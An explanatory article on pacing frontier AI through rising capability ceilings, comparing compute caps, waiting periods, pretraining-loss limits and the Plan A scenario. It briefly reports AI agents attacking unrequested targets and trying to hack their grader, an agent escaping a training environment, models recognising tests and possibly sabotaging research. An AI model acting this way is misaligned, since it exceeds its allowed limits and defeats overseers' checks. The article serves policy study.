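# Capability Ceilings That Rise on a Schedule: Can Limits on Frontier AI Be Raised at a Controlled Pace?

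## What is a capability ceiling that rises on a schedule?

A capability ceiling is a binding limit on how capable the most advanced AI systems may be. A rising ceiling adds a rule, agreed in advance, for raising that limit over time. Those who set it expect developers to pass today's level eventually, and they try to control how soon or under what conditions that happens. Since nobody can measure a model's capability directly, the limit will usually apply to a proxy, such as the amount of computation used to develop the model or its score on a set of tests.

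Most discussion of such limits uses the term "pacing the frontier", where the frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given moment. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without halting it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when systems above a given capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. A ceiling is one way to do this. A government could instead cap the computing power that companies use to develop new models. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls this an input limit and distinguishes it from safety gates, which are standards a developer must meet before going further, and speed limits, which restrict how much progress can be made at a time. A rising ceiling can work as a safety gate or as a speed limit, depending on the rule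 that raises it.

Suppose a law forbids anyone to build an AI system that scores above 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmark tests. The law sets a rising ceiling if it also states when, or on what evidence, the limit will increase to 185. Without such a provision, it is a fixed prohibition, and the limit stays at 180 unless a parliament amends the law. A law that lets developers exceed 180 if they report to a regulator and submit to an audit sets a trigger threshold. A pause doesn't need a score limit. Developers might stop training for six months, for example, and then resume under whatever rules apply at that time.

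In practice, prohibitions, pauses and rising ceilings overlap. A prohibition that legislators reconsider every year is close to a rising ceiling with an unreliable rule, and a pause with stated conditions for ending it is a rising ceiling with a single step. The important distinction is whether the rule for raising the limit exists before anyone wants to raise it.

### Five choices

A rising ceiling must specify what quantity it limits, the level at which it starts, the rule by which it rises, whom it binds, and who decides disputes. If any of these is left open, a developer cannot tell whether it is complying. OpenAI's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, left some of these open. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company suggested a measure and said that limits could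 loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The company did not name a starting level, anyone to check compliance, or a consequence for exceeding the limit.

If the ceiling starts well above the best existing model, developers can keep advancing for a while, and inspectors have time to learn their job before the limit constrains anyone. Starting at or below that model's level amounts to a pause until the first increase. Whoever drafts the limit therefore needs to know how capable companies' in-house models are, as well as the ones they sell.

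A company can promise to observe a ceiling, a legislature can impose one on all the companies in its territory, and governments can bind one another to one by treaty. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, explains that self-restraint is hard to sustain because every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Lifland and colleagues would nevertheless start with American companies only. They argue that this would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to copy from and less advanced methods to steal.

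The drafter must also say which activity the limit covers. A ceiling on releases alone would let a company keep a stronger model to itself and use it for AI research, the use that most worries many supporters of pacing.

Disputes will arise because a company near the limit gains by describing its work favourably. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which uses of computing power count as improving AI capabilities. They wanted a definition that would hold up even if companies relabelled their work to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply in largely the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements. They propose a narrower definition only so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on safety and outsiders can keep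 access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A ceiling on a test score raises similar disputes, so somebody must have the authority to decide which version of the model is tested and with what tools.

### What a limit could apply to

The oldest candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a standard language model a common approximation is

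training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can work this out before training starts, which is a large part of the appeal for lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and attaches duties to that presumption. This is a trigger threshold; developers may cross it.

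Compute is a weaker measure of capability than it seems, because algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a given amount of compute produces, rises as methods improve. Suppose a law permanently caps training at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency triples every year (an invented figure). After two years, developers under the cap can build what would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The limit on capability has therefore risen, at a rate nobody chose. The effect may be large. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a second difficulty early on. Lawmakers had largely assumed that more capable AI would come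 from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text held back from training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39; at a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss (4 and 2 in these examples), so loss is also called "log-perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats prediction and compression of text as equivalent, and regards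 progress at this task as the key to understanding progress in AI generally. Because lower loss means a better model, a capability ceiling expressed in loss sets a minimum loss that developers may not go below, and raising the ceiling means lowering that minimum.

Pretraining loss does not reflect any changes made to a model after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have quite different capabilities.

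The ECI instead scores the finished model on what it can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, dated November 2025, scores about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly seven points wide. If a ceiling rises in steps of five points, a regulator and a developer could disagree about whether a model is over the limit, and the data could support either of them, unless the rule specifies which end of the interval counts.

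Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attributes a drastic acceleration in AI since about the summer of 2026 mainly to this process. At the extreme, models would build more powerful successors with no human involvement. Leicht thinks that even a weaker form, with people still in charge of the research, could move faster than institutions can respond. A limit can address this process directly by restricting which models may do AI research, while leaving companies free to build and sell the rest. For example, a waiting period bars a new model from helping to develop its successors until a set time has passed.

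### Calendar, indexed and milestone rules

A calendar rule raises the limit on set dates. For example, the ceiling might stand at 180 on the ECI on 1 January 2027 and rise by five points every six months. Everyone can plan around such a rule, and it operates without anyone having to certify anything. It also doesn't adjust to events. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years that Epoch AI examined as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. A schedule based on the existing trend just before then would have allowed little more than half of the growth that followed. That would suit drafters who wanted to hold the pace steady, but those who only wanted to rule out sudden jumps would have got a much tighter limit than they intended.

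An indexed rule ties the limit to another quantity, so the limit moves when that quantity does. For example, a rule might forbid companies to train a model that scores more than five points above the best freely downloadable model. The advantage of such a ceiling is that it never holds a company below what the rest of the world already has. But the companies under the ceiling may be able to shift the index. In this example, a developer could publish one of its own models to gain more room, and if several did so in turn, the ceiling would climb without anyone having decided that it should. The limit can also be tied to the frontier itself, with a delay. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

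Under a milestone rule, the ceiling rises when somebody achieves a stated result in safety or monitoring. For example, the ceiling might stay at 180 until independent testers have hidden 100 acts of sabotage in a model's work and the developer's monitors have caught at least 95 of them. It would then move to 185, and a harder test would apply. Pachocki proposed common limits of this type. In Kaplan's summary, developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

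Of the three, the milestone rule is tied most closely to the danger, and it depends most on whoever judges whether the milestone has been met. The ceiling becomes a fixed ban if the milestone can't be reached, and a lenient judge would mean it hardly restrains anyone. The rule is only loosely a schedule, since it sets the order of the steps but not their dates. A drafter could combine rules, for instance by allowing an increase every January only if that year's milestone has been met.

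### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The public argument began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Amodei still thinks that slowing down then would have made little sense, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

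*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) covered the *Pacing the Frontier* letter on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown. They made the request because the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

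In September, the heads of the two best-known laboratories came closer to asking for the slowdown itself. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In his first essay on pacing, published the same month, Amodei cited as reasons recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

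Proposals for actual limits then came within two weeks of one another. On 22 November, Pachocki called for common limits and published OpenAI's loss figures with the proposal. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI improving itself, and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic would meanwhile observe a 14-day waiting period for its own new models, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, and Altman added on X that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures grows. On 4 December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki for Anthropic, published the company's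 loss curve, and described drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

No jurisdiction has yet enacted a rising capability ceiling. Amodei describes the November principles as an early outline of possible legislation, and Leicht complained two weeks earlier that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Lifland and colleagues are less troubled by this, because they think the US government could order American companies to pace development today with very little setup, although preparation would make the order cheaper and more effective.

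## What rising limits have been proposed for frontier AI?

Between August and December 2026, AI company leaders and outside researchers described several limits in enough detail to compare. They can be grouped using Leicht's division into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. A regulator enforces an input limit by counting resources, a safety gate by judging evidence, and a speed limit by tracking elapsed time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence. Few of the designs are strictly rising ceilings. Some restrict what goes into AI research without stating the resulting limit on capability, and some do not specify how the limits would loosen.

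### Where the delay estimates come from

Most of the delay estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Lifland and his co-authors. The group also advocates pacing and proposed several of the designs. Its model of AI progress tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm counts like extra chips. The model estimates when effective compute will reach the level needed for certain milestones.

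One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which fully automates AI research. A third, "top-expert-dominating AI", can do nearly all white-collar work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the last two milestones to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. His figures are medians of wide distributions.

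The dates depend heavily on how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The group used to estimate this from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, in terms of how long it takes a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, see huge weaknesses in that method, since it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long u − 1 takes to double, where u is the uplift, and extrapolate. As an invented example, suppose AI makes engineers twice as fast today and u − 1 doubles every six months. In a year, u − 1 goes from 1 to 4, and engineers work five times as fast as they would without AI.

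A small error in the doubling time moves every later date. The gap between the model's dates with and without a policy is probably more reliable than either date, but it still depends on how much AI is assumed to speed up research.

### Input limits

The most detailed input limit is a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how it would work:

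- The company logs every job that runs on its chips and converts the different chips to a common unit.
- It sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, training better models, and running AI agents that help with either. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities research.
- It publishes the resulting shares, and an independent auditor checks them.
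- It then moves computing power out of capabilities research until it is under the cap.

In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Safety research and other work that does not advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI improves itself at a runaway pace, by a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

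A simple formula shows what the estimate depends on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a relationship from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI agents. If a company cut its research compute from 64% to 15% of the total but kept its labour unchanged, progress would run at (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its former speed. But AI agents also run on chips, and Larsen and Dean count the agents' research under the cap. If labour fell in the same proportion as compute, progress would run at only 23% of its former speed. At 52%, the cap adds a year to research that would otherwise take 13 months, while at 23% it adds a year to research that would otherwise take less than four months. The same cap would therefore delay the intelligence explosion by much longer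 if it were further away than if it were about to begin.

Tadepalli concludes from the formula that the case for restricting research compute is stronger when AI itself accounts for less of the acceleration in research. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for that, he puts AI's share below half.

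Larsen and Dean do not propose a schedule for changing the 15% cap. They want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, because they think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. But because the cap is a percentage, the absolute limit on research compute still rises as companies build data centres, at a pace the regulator has not chosen. If a company's total compute doubles every year, 15% of the new total will exceed 64% of the original total after a little over two years.

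In an earlier design from the same group, Lifland and colleagues suggest minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions. A company would be reluctant to work on valuable capability improvements in public, and outsiders would notice if it did. The government would measure frontier capabilities, perhaps with the ECI plus some private tests, and adjust the minimums in response. This could work as a rising ceiling if the law stated in advance how the minimums would change. If officials decided each time, developers could not predict the limit.

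The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total R&D compute, with a progressive tax below it. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. A separate limit on individual training runs would guard against evasion. The essay argues for caps that rise at an adjustable rate because nobody knows when the critical period will come. Pausing too early would use up time when extra safety work achieves little and stop people from learning when the critical period is likely to begin.

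A government could also limit how fast compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this case and finds that time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had doubled every six months would double every twelve. This result follows from an assumption the paper calls contestable, that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. This assumption rules out runaway software improvement on existing chips, the danger that worries many supporters of pacing.

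All these designs assume that the compute for safety should come at least partly from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions this assumption with an economic model. A company divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but cannot take too much service away from customers or delay any capability beyond a deadline. Taking compute for safety research from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but society also spends longer at each dangerous level.

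In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability at full speed is instead 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research does less than one percentage point better. If that is right, reallocation could provide most of the safety benefit without any delay. But the result depends on how much risk a given amount of safety compute removes, which nobody has measured. Lifland expects researchers to need many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI helping them.

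Leicht is cautious for a different reason. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily. For instance, a company might relabel its research or learn from work it runs for customers. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, but they consider the exact definition unimportant as long as a company cannot use its exempt compute to greatly improve its models.

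### Safety gates

Pachocki's common limits on pretraining loss are safety gates because they depend on monitoring milestones. Amodei's outline for legislation also includes gates. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Subject to a defined administrative process, the government could block training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

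Companies could also include approval requirements in their own safety policies. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a responsible third party should approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. This would give each company some assurance that its competitors were behaving responsibly too.

The most ambitious proposal, the last of the four options from Lifland and colleagues, limits risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the law would set a maximum, such as a less than 1% risk per month of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The maximum would stay fixed, but the permitted level of capability would rise as companies improved their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A company might choose safer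 algorithms that are ten times less efficient to lower its assessed risk.

A limit of 1% a month is less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). Several companies at the limit would together create considerably more.

In August, Lifland and colleagues called this their best guess at the ideal regime, but warned that it would take more preparation than the alternatives and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it more easily because risk assessment is subjective. By 1 December, the group had published a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland cites that post and prefers caps on research compute to Amodei's plan, which would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He still thinks the government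 should be able to block dangerous models, because otherwise companies would be trusted to judge the risks of their own work. But he expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable, given the current state of the science.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes a choice between conditional and unconditional pacing. An unconditional rule, such as a 10% cap on research compute, applies all the time. A conditional rule applies only when a risk assessment or capability test triggers it, so it may slow one company but not its competitor, and may stop applying to that company a week later. Conditional rules also need some kind of input limit, because if a developer fails the assessment, somebody must be able to stop its training runs and know that none are continuing elsewhere.

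Supporters of gates reply that a flat cap slows careful and careless developers alike. Lifland and colleagues themselves made a similar argument in August, writing that when the safety case is strong, letting capabilities advance gives researchers more time with capable models, which can help with safety research. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block companies from using risky models internally than reallocate their compute, mostly as part of a regime based on risk assessment. Amodei believes that the risks depend on how companies build AI and that the right choices can make those risks very small. A gate suits that view because it lets a company proceed once it has made those choices.

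Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, an honest assessor would not let developers past the gate for years, and companies would have a growing incentive to find a lenient assessor. If Amodei is right, developers could pass a gate soon, and a flat cap would hold back models that are safe to build. The delay a gate would cause depends on when developers can satisfy it, so nobody can estimate that delay without first settling how long alignment will take.

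### Speed limits on AI research

Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He points out that companies have used AI in small ways to improve AI for years, for example to make calculations on their chips more efficient, so a ban on the practice would need a line between acceptable and dangerous uses. His proposed law would draw that line by time, barring a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially. The ceiling on models used for research would thus rise whenever a new model completed its wait, lagging the frontier by the length of the waiting period.

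Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. He calls the second assumption generous, and Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its model in many small steps might avoid much of the wait unless the law counted the steps together.

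Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period would delay the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if the company observed it throughout the takeoff, when AI increasingly drives its own improvement. Lifland also sees some value in the practice Anthropic would gain. He would like the legal period to be longer than 90 days.

In both cases, the delay to white-collar automation is about twice the delay to automated research. A simplified calculation suggests why a wait matters more later on. Suppose that capability C grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the model doing the research, and that this model must be L years old:

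growth of C at time t = r × C(t − L)

A wait of L lowers the exponential growth rate of C from r to g, where g = r × e^(−gL). If r is 1 per year, capability would multiply by about 2.7 in a year without a wait. A three-month wait lowers that rate to about 0.82, a cut of less than a fifth. If r is 10, the same wait lowers it to about 3.8, a cut of more than three fifths. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores human researchers, but it shows that the same wait slows a fast process much more than a slow one. A waiting period would therefore achieve little while people still do most of the research.

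Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026). Although six weeks is three times as long as the 14-day wait, Lifland's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, so when pretraining starts, the company can use better methods than it had in November and recover most of the lost time. Delaying pretraining without slowing research also builds up an overhang of unused improvements.

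A model-age cap, such as the nine-month one that Lifland and colleagues suggest, works the same way but with a longer wait. It would slow progress and also postpone the point at which the AI systems doing the research could sabotage it or train their successors to share their own aims. If the cap applied to existing models from the first day, companies would have to go back immediately to nine-month-old research tools, and the initial shock would be much larger than under Amodei's proposal. The estimates for 14 days and for 60 to 90 days suggest a delay of many months, but extrapolating them to a nine-month lag would be guesswork.

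Lifland and Dean distinguish such lags from freezes, which set a capability level above which companies may not use models for AI research. That level stays fixed unless the law also provides for raising it, whereas a lag needs no such provision. Lifland and Dean also distinguish rules that cover only internal use from uniform rules, which cover models that companies sell as well. A company might get around an internal-use rule by using a competitor's newest public model for the research.

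They think compute caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally they would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long term. But they think the two are close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is politically easier.

### Plan A and the long schedule

These measures would add between a few days and about a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A that would add a decade. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. They then advance slowly together, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's announcement of the scenario.

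The agreement relies on controlling hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both governments would order chip makers to sell only to licensed customers and would take part in the audits.

The schedule includes a long pause in the mid-2030s, when the participants hold AI at the top-expert-dominating level, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast discussion of the plan. The number of AI workers continues to grow during the pause, but governments limit that growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme for compute, in which companies buy and sell a limited supply of permits. One doubling a year still means a 32-fold increase in five years, so the pause gives people more time to solve alignment, but the economy keeps changing quickly. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs, and the proceeds of the permit scheme pay for a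 citizens' dividend.

Unlike Lifland's estimates of days and months, the ten-year delay is a prediction that assumes both governments carry out the deal successfully, though imperfectly. The deal itself is a recommendation, not a prediction that the governments will agree to it. The other designs depend on less cooperation. Lifland nonetheless thinks a domestic slowdown alone cannot make the risk very small, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the time safety research needs. He would begin with an immediate pause in AI research to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal such as Plan A.

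| Design | Proposed or adopted by | Metric | How the limit loosens | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Larsen and Dean | Share of compute spent on capabilities research (15%) | No set rule, but the absolute amount grows with the company's total compute | About 1 year to the intelligence explosion |
| Compute minimums | Lifland and colleagues | Shares for customers (70%) and transparent safety research (25%) | Government adjusts the shares as it measures capabilities | – |
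| Maximum risk | Lifland and colleagues | Assessed existential risk (such as 1% a month) | Capability may rise as safety cases improve | Depends on when developers can meet the standard |
| Legal waiting period | Amodei | Time before a new model may do AI research (60–90 days) | Each model becomes available when its wait ends | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to white-collar automation |
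| Voluntary waiting period | Anthropic | Same, for its own models (14 days) | Same | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Pretraining delay | Anthropic | Start of the next pretraining run (at least six weeks) | Ends in January 2027 | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Model-age cap | Lifland and colleagues | Age of models used for AI research (about nine months) | Follows the frontier with a fixed lag | – |
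| Plan A | AI Futures Project | Capability level, and growth in compute | Hold at top-expert level in the mid-2030s; superintelligence in 2040 | About 10 years to superintelligence, if the deal succeeds |

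## What should the ceiling be measured in?

A poorly chosen measure could hold back harmless models while letting dangerous ones through. A good measure would rise with the capabilities that worry people, mean the same thing at every company, and be hard for developers to manipulate. Developers would also know its value before training ended, while they could still stop. Training compute, the usual measure in AI law, meets this last condition, but the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. The main alternatives are pretraining loss, composite benchmark scores, the length of task a model can complete, and the speed of AI research.

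A ceiling also gives companies near the limit a reason to manipulate scores downward. Companies normally want high scores to advertise, but these companies would want low ones, and making a capable model do badly on a test is much easier than making a weak one do well.

### Pretraining loss

A model's loss on a test text of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where each p is the model's probability for the correct next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2 after reading "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1 (invented figures). The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.54. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.4 would have a loss of 1.07.

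*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's measurements of its models' loss on code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, regardless of how much of the research AI does. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, where a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one half. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and thinks companies may not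 be testing for them.

Pachocki also expects oversight to get harder at the same time. Developers now rely heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expects such methods to work less well, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on what to disclose, and on how to evaluate these models and challenge their safety cases before the models are first used. His common limits would be based on loss and other measurements. To pass the first limit, developers would have to reach a monitoring milestone, which might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would work the same way.

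This is a milestone rule with no numbers set. Pachocki expects new capabilities in the 0.68 to 0.7 window, but he does not say that the first limit should be there. According to Manheim, three OpenAI employees told critics that the company was not yet making a specific proposal.

Pretraining loss may soon reach the window. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026, to the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and about 0.156 per year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the window would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

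The later rate is less certain than the earlier one because it covers only about nine months of releases. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code might exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models whose parameters anyone can download, and got much the same results from code, web text and other material. That weakens the objection, although Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

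OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look sharper.

Tokenizers matter even more when a regulator compares companies. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,300, the first model has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the second has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window.

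Each company currently uses its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are comparable. A regulator could standardize the units by dividing a model's total loss on a text by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared test text. The text would have to be new or secret, since a model that had trained on it would predict it too well.

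Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, raises three problems that a shared text would not solve. One is that loss misses what models learn after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's internal ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
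| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but not the upper bound that a ceiling needs.

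The second problem is that a company could game the measure by changing its training so that measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives Z a probability of zero.

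An auditor would notice that, but a company could do the same thing more discreetly. Suppose tokens containing Z make up 1% of the test text, and a model gives each a probability of one in a million. This would raise its loss by about 0.13, enough to hide ten months of progress at the 2026 rate. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would still be ambiguous, because a company might have good reasons to adopt an unusual tokenizer or to train its models to predict several tokens at once. Manheim concedes that a company could easily sabotage a known test, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game than loss.

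Kaplan's remaining objection is that a loss limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A company that could not improve its pretrained models would have more reason to add reinforcement learning environments quickly.

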